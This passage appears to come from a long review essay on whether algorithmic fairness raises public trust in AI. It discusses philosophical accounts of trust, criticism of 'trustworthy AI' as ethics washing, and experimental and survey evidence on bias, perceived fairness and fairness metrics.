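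He then argues that the rational account describes reliance, not trust. People who use a lift are disappointed when it breaks down, but they don't feel betrayed. To show that the difference matters between people too, Ryan uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last, but they have no reason to trust him.

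Potter's example shows that equal treatment alone may not produce trust. If a lender equalises its error rates only because the law requires it, applicants may rely on the results and still expect the lender to go back to its old model once enforcement weakens. They would trust the law, or the people who enforce it, more than they trust the lender.

Ryan's practical concern is that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it, as if a car company could blame a crash on the decisions of its self-driving software. He doesn't object to trusting organisations. An eBay user, for example, can rely on the site's algorithms and trust the company to deal with fraud. His argument therefore counts against the phrase "trustworthy AI" more than against the hope that fair lenders will earn trust.

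Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing what the other will do. People aren't peers of software, and she argues that they should not need to trust it, because developers can build AI that others can check. Companies can log who wrote the code, which data they used and how they tested the system. After every fatal crash of a driverless car, she writes, people knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. She would hold organisations liable for the damage their software causes unless they can prove due diligence.

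In *Posts in 2018*, a page on her website, Bryson draws the policy lesson from a related paper with Paul Rauwolf: "The more you know, the less you need to trust". If she is right, publishing a lender's error rates would reduce the public's need for trust more than it would increase trust. A survey that found no rise in trust afterwards would then not mean that publishing the rates had failed.

The weakness of this argument is that few applicants can read a log or repeat an audit. They depend on auditors, regulators and courts to do it for them, and must decide whether to trust those people. Accountability therefore mostly moves the need for trust from the software to the people who check it. Bryson might accept this, since she wants institutions to become more trustworthy.

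#### Ethics washing

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group, objects to the motives behind the language of trust. He attacked the group's guidelines when they came out in April 2019. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces extracts in which he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argues that good, robust technology would help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. He thinks talk of trustworthy AI is about developing future markets, with ethical debate as decoration for an investment strategy.

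Times Higher Education reports that he defines ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. A fairness principle that names no metric suits this purpose, because a company can announce it without changing anything. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decisions, says in *No red lines* that industry weakened the guidelines by keeping out red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be off limits.

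Later events only partly support Metzinger. The AI Act followed the guidelines, so they did not prevent regulation, but the postponement of its high-risk rules fits his warning about delay. His own opinion of the guidelines was mixed, since AlgorithmWatch quotes him as calling them the best document on the subject so far. His criticism of motives also doesn't settle whether fairness raises trust, because it might do so even if a company promotes it only to sell more products.

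### Warranted trust as a legitimate aim

A defender of trust as a goal can accept O'Neill's point and aim only for trust that a system deserves. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, work out what this would mean. They treat all trust in AI as trust in a "contract", by which they mean a specific expectation about what the system will do. Each requirement in the European guidelines can supply one, and one of their own examples is "I trust you to not discriminate based on race". Their definitions run as follows:

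- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she believes it is trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, changing the model's ability to keep the contract would then change her trust.

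The last definition provides a test. Suppose the lender secretly changed its model to approve only half of the good payers in group B instead of 90%. If applicants trusted it as much as before not to discriminate, their trust was unwarranted even before the change, when the model was trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. The model may well be good, since companies with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, but making it worse would not affect her trust.

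Jacovi and colleagues also want people to distrust a model on any contract it can't keep. An explanation that reveals bias can therefore succeed by lowering trust. It may also raise trust in one respect while lowering it in another. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a credit model is right 80% of the time for group A and 20% of the time for group B, or half the time overall. A loan officer who learns this can tell when to believe the model, so it becomes more useful to her. An applicant from group B who learns the same fact has good reason to distrust it.

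Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reasons and finding that this matches one's idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. A test showing that a model performs equally well on large, representative sets of people of different races could support extrinsic trust in its fairness. The test cases have to resemble those the model will handle in use, and the test has to measure the right thing.

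Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the right thing is difficult when fairness metrics conflict. In the loan example, the lender could pass a test of equalised odds while applicants took "we do not discriminate" to mean equal approval rates. Their trust would depend on a real property of the system, but not the one they had in mind. Jacovi and colleagues answer that the contract has to be explicit, so the lender would have to say which kind of fairness it had tested.

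Ryan would object that all this is reliance rather than trust. The disagreement is partly about words, since Jacovi and colleagues say their concept is inspired by trust between people but not identical to it. They also share Ryan's concern about responsibility, and they speak of contracts partly because the term implies an obligation on the developer. Jacovi and colleagues use "trustworthiness" to mean a real attribute of a system, although Mehrotra and colleagues note that some researchers use the word for people's perception of that attribute.

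More seriously, the account fits users better than subjects. Jacovi and colleagues note that a loan applicant can trust a credit model in their sense if she can choose whether to use it, which many subjects cannot do.

### Trust follows performance, benefit and institutions

Some researchers doubt that fairness has much influence on trust. Nobody named here defends every part of this position. Different researchers emphasise performance, benefit or institutions, and few say outright that fairness does not matter.

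The performance argument is that people trust what they can see working. Peter Hancock and colleagues (2011) combined the results of earlier research on trust in robots and concluded that a robot's performance influenced trust more than the characteristics of the person or the setting did. They did not compare fairness with the other factors, so their conclusion suggests what matters most for trust in a tool but not in a system that judges people.

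Unfairness between groups is also much harder to observe than poor performance. A loan officer finds out when borrowers default, but an applicant who knows ten other people who applied can't reliably detect the 14-point gap in approval rates. Someone would need the results of about 170 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The argument from benefit is that people judge technology largely by what it does for them. A driver has a reason to trust a navigation app that saves her 20 minutes a day, whatever its effect on traffic in poorer neighbourhoods. Someone who gains from a biased system may also have a reason not to ask about the bias.

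The argument from institutions starts from the fact that most people are subjects of AI, not users. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that they can therefore relate to it only as an abstraction, "AI-as-an-institution". They do not examine individual models, just as airline passengers do not inspect engines. Their trust depends on "facework", the sociological term for encounters with people who represent the larger system, and on signs that someone is in control. The paper concludes that the public will trust AI only if strong regulation gives people some guarantee of protection from harm.

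*Fiduciary Responsibility* (2023) also explains public acceptance of AI through the organisations that deploy it. It uses the recreancy theorem from risk research, which says that trust in an institution depends on whether people think it is competent and meets its duty to act in their interest. ("Recreancy" is an old word for failing in a duty.) Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, who run large international surveys on trust in AI, combine several of these arguments. They give most weight to confidence in institutions but also count expected benefits.

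*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) also draws attention to the people responsible for a system, and finds a lack of clear evidence on whether, how and when following ethical principles helps build trust. Laux and colleagues make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act. These are reasons to doubt that fairness raises trust, but a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that there is none.

People who think fairness earns trust can reply that this position wrongly separates fairness from qualities such as accuracy. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) counts equal performance across protected groups as part of a system's ability, alongside overall accuracy. If so, a survey that asks people to rank accuracy against fairness may separate things those people experience together.

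Fairness may also be one of the reasons people trust institutions. Tyler's Chicago interviews suggest that people judge courts and police largely by how fairly they behave. An institution that discriminates also fails in its duty to some of the people in its care. If fairness does affect trust in institutions, an institution's record of fairness would affect trust in its AI even if the fairness of a particular model did not. Supporters of the institutional argument could accept this and still deny that reducing a gap in error rates would change public opinion.

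Trust in institutions also may not carry over to algorithms. Knowles and colleagues cite research in which some people, including Bitcoin users, preferred the authority of algorithms because they distrusted conventional institutions. Similarly, a person who thinks that loan officers are prejudiced might welcome a formula in their place.

Even if regulation reassures people, the result may not be trust. Knowles and colleagues describe confidence in laws and sanctions as "deterrence-based trust". Dietz and Den Hartog, whose work Toreini and colleagues use, count the same attitude as a form of distrust, because the person feels safe only when the other side has no chance to harm her. A survey would probably record an applicant who says "I trust the bank because the regulator is watching" as trusting the bank, although she distrusts it by Dietz and Den Hartog's definition.

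### The factual questions in dispute

Evidence can help to decide whether fairness earns trust or has little effect on it because performance, benefit and institutions matter much more, but it can't settle whether organisations owe people fairness. The two views about trust lead to different expectations on five questions.

| Question | If fairness earns trust | If performance, benefit and institutions matter more |
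|---|---|---|
| Does trust fall when people learn that a system is biased? | Yes, clearly, even among people whom the bias does not harm | Only a little, or mainly among people whom it harms |
| Do people perceive fairness accurately? | Well enough for a fairer system to seem fairer | Poorly, because they judge by the result they got or by who runs the system |
| Do people notice bias without help? | Often enough for trust to respond | Rarely |
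| How much does fairness count beside other qualities? | About as much as accuracy | Much less than accuracy, benefit or confidence in institutions |
| What happened after real systems proved unfair? | Trust fell and recovered only after a remedy | Trust and use changed little, or people blamed the institution |

Those who want only warranted trust care about the answers for a different reason. If people can't perceive fairness or notice bias, much of their trust in fair systems is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would stay the same if the systems became unfair. If disclosing bias lowers trust, disclosure is working as it should, although a company that wants to increase acceptance would see the same result as a reason not to disclose bias.

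Answering the question about disclosure would not show that fairness raises trust, because people may take fair treatment for granted. In that case, they would lose trust if they learned that a system was biased, but gain none if a company proved that its system was fair. The guidelines predict a gain, so testing them requires comparing people who learn that a system is fair with people who learn nothing about its fairness.

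## Whether trust falls when people are shown that a system is biased

People usually trust a system less after researchers show them that it is biased, but the drop tends to be modest, and small biases often have no detectable effect. None of the experiments described here found a complete loss of trust, although Lindermayr and colleagues write that a system people see as unjust "will not be trusted, accepted, or considered legitimate".

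There is little research on this question. Afroogh and colleagues sorted 329 papers on trust in AI by subject and counted nine on fairness, compared with 53 on explainability and transparency. Only some studies of fairness and trust change how fair a system is and then measure trust, and these generally tell participants about the bias or show them the figures. Outside the laboratory, people may have to notice bias for themselves, which is harder.

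### A robo-adviser that favours men

*Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (Draws, Szlávik and colleagues, 2021) asked 489 people to imagine that their bank offered an "AI advisor" that recommended savings strategies and investments. Participants first read that the balances of customers who used it grew by an average of 20% a year, compared with 10% for other customers. They rated their trust in it and said whether they would use it and expected to benefit from it. They then saw a table that split the results by sex and answered the same questions again.

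The second table came in four versions, and each participant saw one of them at random:

| Version | Men's growth | Women's growth | Participants | Switched from "would use" to "would not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 20% | 20% | 124 | 1 (0.8%) |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 121 | 9 (7.4%) |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 121 | 23 (19.0%) |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 122 | 16 (13.1%) |

The adviser's overall performance was the same in every version, averaging 20% across all users. With little bias, women still gained from using it. With strong bias they gained nothing, and with extreme bias they would have done better without it.

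Trust changed by different amounts in the four groups, but when the researchers compared the groups in pairs, only the extreme-bias group differed significantly from the no-bias group. With about 120 people in each group and a strict threshold for significance, the study was likely to detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller loss of trust from less extreme bias.

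Willingness to use the adviser followed a different pattern: more people gave up on it under strong bias (23) than under extreme bias (16), although the difference could be chance. The published counts also don't separate men from women, which matters because a woman who learned that the adviser did nothing for women had a selfish reason to stop using it, whatever she thought about fairness.

The claim about "advantaged users" in the paper's title is based on the trust results instead. Men could see that they would still benefit from a biased adviser, while women expected less benefit as the bias grew. Even so, the effect of bias on trust did not differ significantly between men and women. That result alone doesn't show that the effect was the same, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well rival models predict the data. A model in which bias had the same effect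 on both sexes predicted the data 3.6 times as well as one in which the effects differed, which is only moderate evidence. The better model also included an overall difference between men and women in how much their trust changed, so the researchers overstate their findings when they conclude that both lost the same amount.

If men did lose trust, they may have been thinking of women they care about, as Draws and colleagues suggest. They may also have doubted the adviser's competence. Participants rated their trust by agreeing or disagreeing with the statement "In general, the AI advisor can be trusted to make correct recommendations". An adviser that leaves women worse off than no adviser at all is giving half its customers bad recommendations, so even someone with no interest in equality could trust it less. Only the version whose advice did harm had a significant effect on trust. The experiment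 shows that people trust a badly biased adviser less, but not whether they do so because it is unfair or because its advice is bad.

The participants also gave their second answers within minutes of the first, since the researchers excluded anyone who took more than ten minutes over the task. Some may have guessed what the second table was for. The result is also weak evidence of how long the distrust would last.

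### Small and large gaps in hiring

In *Understanding Relations Between Perception of Fairness and Trust in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Zhou, Verma and colleagues (2021) varied bias more finely. They asked 20 people, mostly university students, to act as recruiters with help from a simulated system that shortlisted job applicants. Each participant judged 22 shortlists. The gap between the shares of men and women on the list, which measured how far the system was from demographic parity, ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers told participants to assume that the system's accuracy stayed the same.

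Trust fell as the gap grew, but it did not differ significantly between gaps of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In one of the tasks with a gap of 0.3, the system shortlisted four of five men and five of ten women, so the women's rate was 62.5% of the men's. American enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Participants rated the system significantly less fair at 0.3 than at 0. A recruiter might therefore consider a gap of this size unfair and still trust the system about as much as before.

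The study had 20 participants, so this result is tentative. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Someone whose trust moved between 3.0 and 3.5 on the five-point scale therefore counts the same as someone whose trust moved between 1 and 5, which means the results show the direction of the change but not its size.

The order of the questions may have made the link look stronger. After every shortlist, participants first said whether the system treated men and women fairly, then answered six questions about trust. The shortlists showed little besides the numbers of men and women, so participants could easily have guessed that the researchers expected their trust to fall as the gap widened.

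### Biased algorithms in government

In the largest of these experiments, *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) recruited 1,460 American adults online and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant read about a local government algorithm that predicted either a detainee's risk of failing to appear for trial or a child's risk of abuse or neglect. One group learned nothing bad about the algorithm. The others read that it was biased, that nobody could explain its recommendations, or that it had replaced human contact.

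On a scale from −10 to 10, people who read about bias trusted the algorithm's decisions 1.33 points less than those who read nothing bad about it. Lack of transparency reduced trust by 0.84 points, and lack of human contact by 0.41, which was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues rank fairness first based on such results, but the half-point difference between bias and lack of transparency could be due to chance.

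A drop of 1.33 points is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about bias would be less trusting about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if bias had no effect. Draws and colleagues would usually have missed an effect of this size, which may be why they found no significant effect for the two smaller biases.

The experiment is better evidence about public trust than the one on the robo-adviser because participants objected to bias against others. The researchers did not expect most of them to be among the people whom such algorithms judge. Conservatives liked the algorithms more than liberals did in almost every version, but bias lowered both groups' opinions by statistically similar amounts. This suggests that discrimination worries people on both sides of the American dispute over which bias matters, at least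 when they are told about a specific case.

The vignettes' wording followed news coverage of real systems, so it resembled what people might read. The vignettes therefore tested a journalist's description of bias rather than a fairness metric. They didn't vary the size of the bias, and participants couldn't tell whether the gap was two points or twenty.

Draws and colleagues and Schiff and colleagues both collected their data in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. People now have much more experience of AI, which may have changed what they expect from it. None of the later experiments described here repeats either study's design.

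### Who loses trust

A more recent study found larger differences between groups. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which people saw conversations with ChatGPT, some with racial or gender disparities in salary in the chatbot's answers. Black Americans and women rated language models as more trustworthy after seeing unbiased answers than after seeing prejudiced ones, and this higher rating accounted for a stronger intention to use them.

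By contrast, White Americans were more likely to intend to use the models when the prejudice confirmed their own implicit racial bias (associations people may hold without endorsing them). The same was true of men when the answers matched their implicit gender bias. These participants may have thought the biased answers were correct.

Petzel and Sowerby's result for white Americans and men seems to conflict with the finding that men lost trust in a robo-adviser that favoured men, but the first concerns the intention to use a system and the second concerns trust. A man might trust a biased system less and still use it because it serves him. The kinds of bias also differ. A table in which women's savings grow by 5% and men's by 35% shows harm, whereas a prejudiced user may agree with a chatbot that suggests a lower salary for a woman.

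If bias mainly puts off the people it harms, a company that looks only at average trust could miss the effect. Petzel and Sowerby warn that this effect could widen gaps in education and work, because people who avoid AI tools may miss out on their benefits.

People may also be more forgiving of algorithms than of other people. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that participants felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. Participants were also less inclined to attribute prejudice to the algorithm and less likely to hold the company responsible. Similarly, A. J. Wang found in 2018 that people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from algorithms than from humans, according to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 studies by Starke, Baleis and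 colleagues (2021).

People can lose trust in something without being outraged by it, as a customer might with a faulty brake. But whether the bias comes from a person or an algorithm may affect which part of trust suffers. A biased manager gives people reason to doubt the manager's goodwill and integrity, while a biased algorithm may just seem badly made. If so, a company that discriminates through software could lose less of its customers' trust than one whose staff discriminate.

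### What people do when they know about the bias

People risk nothing when they rate their trust in a system. In *Trust in Fair Algorithms*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues instead measured how far people followed a biased system when money was at stake. In December 2023 they asked 103 people to estimate the probability that each of ten anonymous Americans had a job, using census details such as age and education. A more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of a £2 bonus. After each first estimate, participants saw a model's prediction and a reminder of how accurate the model was for men and for women, and could then revise their answer.

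The fair model was right about 79.4% of the time for men and 79.2% for women. The unfair model was more accurate for men, at 82.0%, and equally accurate for women, at 79.2%, so anyone who cared only about the bonus should have preferred it.

Participants nevertheless moved slightly further toward the fair model's predictions. On average, they moved 0.52 of the distance to the fair model's estimate and 0.48 of the distance to the unfair model's, a measure called weight of advice. The researchers then revealed each person's gender and allowed another revision. This time participants relied more on the unfair model (0.45) than on the fair one (0.41). Neither difference was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.061 and p = 0.052), and fairness had no significant effect at either stage in a regression analysis.

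The reversal may be noise, but it also has a sensible explanation, since participants who knew that a profile belonged to a man also knew that the unfair model was more reliable for it. Cerrato and colleagues call the study a pilot and planned a larger one. The pilot suggests that an accuracy gap of under three points has little effect on how much people rely on a model, and that any effect might depend on what else they know.

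Two other experiments also found little change in behaviour. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants were subject to a model's decisions and could try to improve their qualifications. In one part of the study, neither the model's fairness nor the participant's group reliably affected engagement with the model. In another part, participants rated the unfair model as less fair on average. Mean perceived fairness was 19.37 under the fair model, compared with 18.75 in one group and 17.26 in the other under the unfair model.

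*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested 48 people who made parole decisions with help from an AI system. They agreed with the system 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% of the time with them. Neither their agreement nor their confidence in their decisions differed significantly. Agreement is an imperfect measure of trust, since people can reach the same conclusion as the system independently.

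All three experiments are small or use mild treatments, so they can't rule out an effect on behaviour. But they do show that a lower rating on a questionnaire is poor evidence that people will stop using a system.

### Whether proof of fairness raises trust

Most of these experiments can't test the guidelines' prediction that fairness raises trust. Zhou and colleagues compared more and less biased shortlists, and Cerrato and colleagues compared a fair model with an unfair one. In both cases, a difference in trust could mean that fairness raised it, that bias lowered it, or both. Schiff and colleagues compared bad news with no news but did not test good news.

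The robo-adviser experiment offers one indirect test. The 124 people in the group without bias first saw only overall results, and then learned that men and women did equally well. Two of them then switched to saying they would use the adviser, and one switched to saying they would not. Evidence of equal treatment therefore changed very few answers, although people who had already said "yes" could not give a more favorable one.

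*Effects of Fairness and Explanation on Trust in Ethical AI* (2022) reports more direct evidence from a health insurance experiment, in which fairness affected trust only when fairness was low. In a companion experiment with 25 students, each task came with either a statement that men paid €30 more for insurance than women with similar profiles, a statement that the system treated men and women similarly, or no information about fairness. The students trusted the system significantly less when they read that it was biased. They trusted it slightly more when they read that it was fair than when they read nothing about fairness, but the difference was not significant.

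This is the pattern to expect if people take fair treatment for granted. In the loan example, correcting a biased model might preserve people's trust in the lender without increasing it.

The result could be different for people who start out suspicious. Someone whose family has often faced discrimination may not assume that a bank's algorithm is fair, so proof that it is might raise her trust. A sample of 25 students is too small to test this or to rule out a modest gain in trust for everyone. A real company would also have to persuade people that its claim was true, whereas participants in an experiment have little reason to doubt the researcher.

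### Why correlations between fairness and trust are higher

Studies that simply ask people about fairness and trust often find a much stronger link. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, showed 58 people cases in which an automated system had refused someone a loan. Participants then rated the system on several scales. The correlation between procedural fairness and trustworthiness was 0.78, and between informational fairness and trustworthiness it was 0.72. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

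Schoeffer and colleagues varied how much information people got about the decision, not how fair the system was. Those who got the most information gave higher ratings for fairness, trustworthiness and understanding. The researchers urge "utmost caution" in interpreting the numbers because the sample was so small.

In other studies, perceived fairness is often but not always linked to trust. According to Starke and colleagues, several studies by the communication researcher Donghee Shin and co-authors found that people who thought an algorithm was fair also trusted its recommendations more. Maria Kasinidou and colleagues asked people about different ways of dividing money between loan applicants and found no correlation between fairness and trust.

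Shin used structural equation models, which assume that the researcher's diagram of causes is right and estimate how strong each link between a set of ratings would be. Starke and colleagues describe this work as causal analysis, but Lindermayr and colleagues think people's trust in a company may make them judge its algorithm fair. A simple model in which trust affects perceived fairness can fit the same correlation as well as one in which perceived fairness affects trust.

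Even if perceived fairness does increase trust, the correlation between them can overstate the effect. Someone who likes technology, or who tends to tick "agree", will give high ratings to both. The questions can also overlap, since integrity is part of the usual definition of trust and a sense of justice is part of integrity. Researchers call the result common method bias, meaning that two ratings move together partly because the same person gave them in the same questionnaire.

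A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness increases trust by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that a general liking for the system raises fairness ratings by 0.7 standard deviations and trust ratings, separately, by 0.6. The correlation between the two ratings is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

A researcher who treated this correlation as the effect of fairness would estimate that effect at more than twice its true size. Even if fairness had no effect on trust, the correlation would be 0.42.

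Researchers can try to remove such influences by measuring them and adjusting for them. In Schoeffer and colleagues' study, people who knew more about AI gave higher ratings for both kinds of fairness and for trustworthiness. Adjusting for this knowledge with the published figures lowers the correlation between procedural fairness and trustworthiness only from 0.78 to about 0.74, so knowledge explains little of the link. But this adjustment can't remove influences that nobody measured, such as a general liking for the system or a habit of agreeing.

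Flaws in measurement can also make the link look weaker than it is. Random error in the answers weakens correlations, and it is a particular problem for short questionnaires. Seven of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed measured fairness with a single question, and the review found no validated scale for the perceived fairness of algorithms. Poor measures could hide a real relationship, which is one possible reason for a null result.

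Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers choose at random who learns about the bias. People who like technology, or tend to agree with everything, should be about equally common in each group. But an experiment measures the effect of what the researchers told people, which is not quite the effect of perceived fairness. Schiff and colleagues' description of bias lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they did not measure how much it lowered perceived fairness. If it lowered perceived fairness by a full standard deviation, a causal effect as large as Schoeffer and colleagues' correlation would have reduced trust by 0.78 standard deviations, about three times the observed drop. The two results would agree if the description lowered perceived fairness by only a third of a standard deviation.

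Measuring perceived fairness in the same experiment would help only if news of bias reduces trust through perceived fairness alone. It may not, because people can also take bias as a sign that a system gives bad advice, as the robo-adviser study shows. To separate these reactions, researchers would need to vary how a system treats different groups while keeping its advice equally accurate for each, then ask participants about its competence and integrity separately.

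## What makes people judge an algorithm to be fair

Fairness can raise trust in the way the guidelines expect only if a system that meets a fairness metric also seems fair to people. Often it may not, because people favour different metrics depending on how researchers ask, and their judgement of a system depends heavily on whether it gave them what they wanted.

Much of the evidence comes from the review by Starke and colleagues, who searched in March 2021 for studies of perceived fairness. The 39 studies they found contain more than 25,000 observations, almost all from Western democracies, and 23 of the studies took place in the United States.

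### Which metric people prefer

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to find out which metric ordinary people have in mind when they call an algorithm discriminatory. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half judged algorithms that predict whether defendants will reoffend, and the rest judged ones that predict skin cancer.

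Each screen showed the race and sex of ten people, what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted about them, and what had happened. The participant picked the more discriminatory algorithm and explained why. After at most 20 choices, the researchers calculated which of four metrics best fitted the person's answers. A program chose each question based on the earlier answers, because random questions would have taken at least 600 rounds to give a clear result. The table shows the share of participants the researchers could match to a metric with a likelihood above 80%.

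| Metric | Crime prediction | Skin cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates (equivalent to predictive parity) | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates (equivalent to equal opportunity) | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had predicted that most people would favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer, but both predictions were wrong. In the crime scenario, the preference for demographic parity varied little with sex, race, age, education or politics.

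Demographic parity is also the only one of the four metrics that people can check without knowing the actual outcomes. One participant objected that an algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend, without mentioning whether they did. Participants may therefore have chosen the easiest comparison rather than the one they would defend on reflection. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues showed a smaller sample the figures for all four metrics. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for skin cancer, so they overstate the result when they say that most people preferred it in both cases.

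The four metrics also did not include equal false positive rates, the subject of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. The researchers tried that metric only in a separate analysis without demographic parity, and there they couldn't confidently match most participants to any metric. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked each of 502 participants to compare two models for deciding whether to grant bail. Starke and colleagues report that participants preferred a model with equal false positive rates to one with equal accuracy. This is consistent with the earlier study's preference for demographic parity, since hardly anyone in that study favoured equal accuracy either.

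In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked about three ways a loan officer could allocate $50,000 between two people who had each applied for all of it. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to their repayment rates. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives them $31,818 and $18,182.

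In the first experiment, 200 people rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one at every pair of rates tested, and as fairer than giving everything to the better payer unless the rates were very far apart. In the second experiment, 1,800 people also learned the applicants' race, and they still preferred the proportional split overall. When the rates were far apart, however, they rated giving everything to the better payer as fairer than splitting the money equally, but only if the better payer was black. The researchers take this as some support for affirmative action. The same split at the same rates can therefore seem more or less fair depending on who benefits, which a metric that treats groups interchangeably cannot reflect.

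Saxena and colleagues compared two individuals, so their result is not evidence for any metric that compares groups. The proportional rule would also suit a bank poorly. If two applicants had repayment rates of 90% and 10%, the second would get $5,000 and probably not repay it.

Explaining a fairness metric to people, such as loan applicants, may not persuade them to accept it. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha et al., 2020) studied how well people without technical training understand such metrics. According to Starke and colleagues, those who understood the metric were more likely to reject it. They may have noticed its drawbacks, or people who are good with numbers may be more critical in general.

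### Gaps that people think have a good reason

People sometimes accept or even prefer a gap between groups if they think it has a legitimate cause. Researchers study this in cases of infra-marginality, where groups differ in their underlying risks, so fairness metrics differ between them even if the system applies the same standard to everyone. The name refers to people who are far from the margin, or cut-off, for a decision. Error rates include these people, so the rates depend on how many each group contains.

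Suppose every loan applicant has either a 95% or a 20% chance of repaying, and a lender approves only those with a 95% chance, regardless of group. If 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of the 1,000 in group B have a 95% chance, the lender will refuse 5% of the applicants who would have repaid in group A and 17% in group B. This violates equalised odds, even though the lender treats applicants with the same chance of repaying identically.

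Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested how people react to such differences. They described a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Participants read how accurate a model was when developers trained it on each race separately, and how much data there was for each. They then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. If the separate models were right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B, for example, the options were:

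- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

Each participant rated 28 versions of this question. When the separate models were equally accurate, people preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, people gave the highest average ratings to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy. They also rated it higher than the system that raised both races to the higher accuracy, but that difference was mostly not statistically significant.

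Surprisingly, people did not clearly prefer raising both races to the higher level, which would help Race B without hurting Race A. The researchers suggest that participants treated the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that the system could do so well for Race B.

The amount of data mattered because it suggested a cause for the accuracy gap. When the race with the less accurate model also had less data, participants' ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that race had more data, participants usually rated keeping the gap as significantly fairer than the alternatives. They seem to have reasoned that developers can correct a shortage of data, while a gap despite plentiful data means that the task is harder for one group.

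The sample limits how far these findings apply to the public. The researchers recruited people through a university's engineering mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, and kept 85 of the 380 who started the survey. Most of the 85 rated their own knowledge of machine learning as above average. The same people rated all three systems, but the researchers used statistical tests designed for separate groups, so the exact significance levels deserve little weight.

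Tong and colleagues also varied accuracy, not base rates. Someone who accepts that cancer is harder to detect in one group might not accept that group B should get fewer loans because fewer of its members repay, especially if they blame past discrimination for the difference in repayment.

### The inputs and the politics of the person judging

People also judge an algorithm by the information it uses. According to Starke and colleagues, Nina Grgić-Hlača and co-authors identified eight properties of an input that affect whether people think its use is fair. The most important were whether the input is relevant, whether it is reliable and whether it causes the outcome in question. By these standards, a lender that uses an applicant's debts will seem fairer than one that uses her postcode, even if their models have the same error rates.

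Julian Nyarko and colleagues (2020) found that people generally disliked using race or sex to predict the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. Support rose substantially once people read that including them could lead to better results for minority groups. Loan applicants who object to a separate cut-off for each group might likewise accept it once they learn its purpose.

Political outlook affects these judgements. Two of Grgić-Hlača's studies found that conservatives considered the use of sensitive inputs such as race and sex fairer than liberals did. Liberals' ratings also fell much further than conservatives' when an input increased the disparity between groups. In the more recent study, which concerned bail decisions, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that personal experience of the setting also mattered. They recommend considering differences in both politics and experience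 when choosing members of oversight bodies. A committee of people with similar views could approve inputs that much of the public considers unfair.

### Getting the decision one wanted

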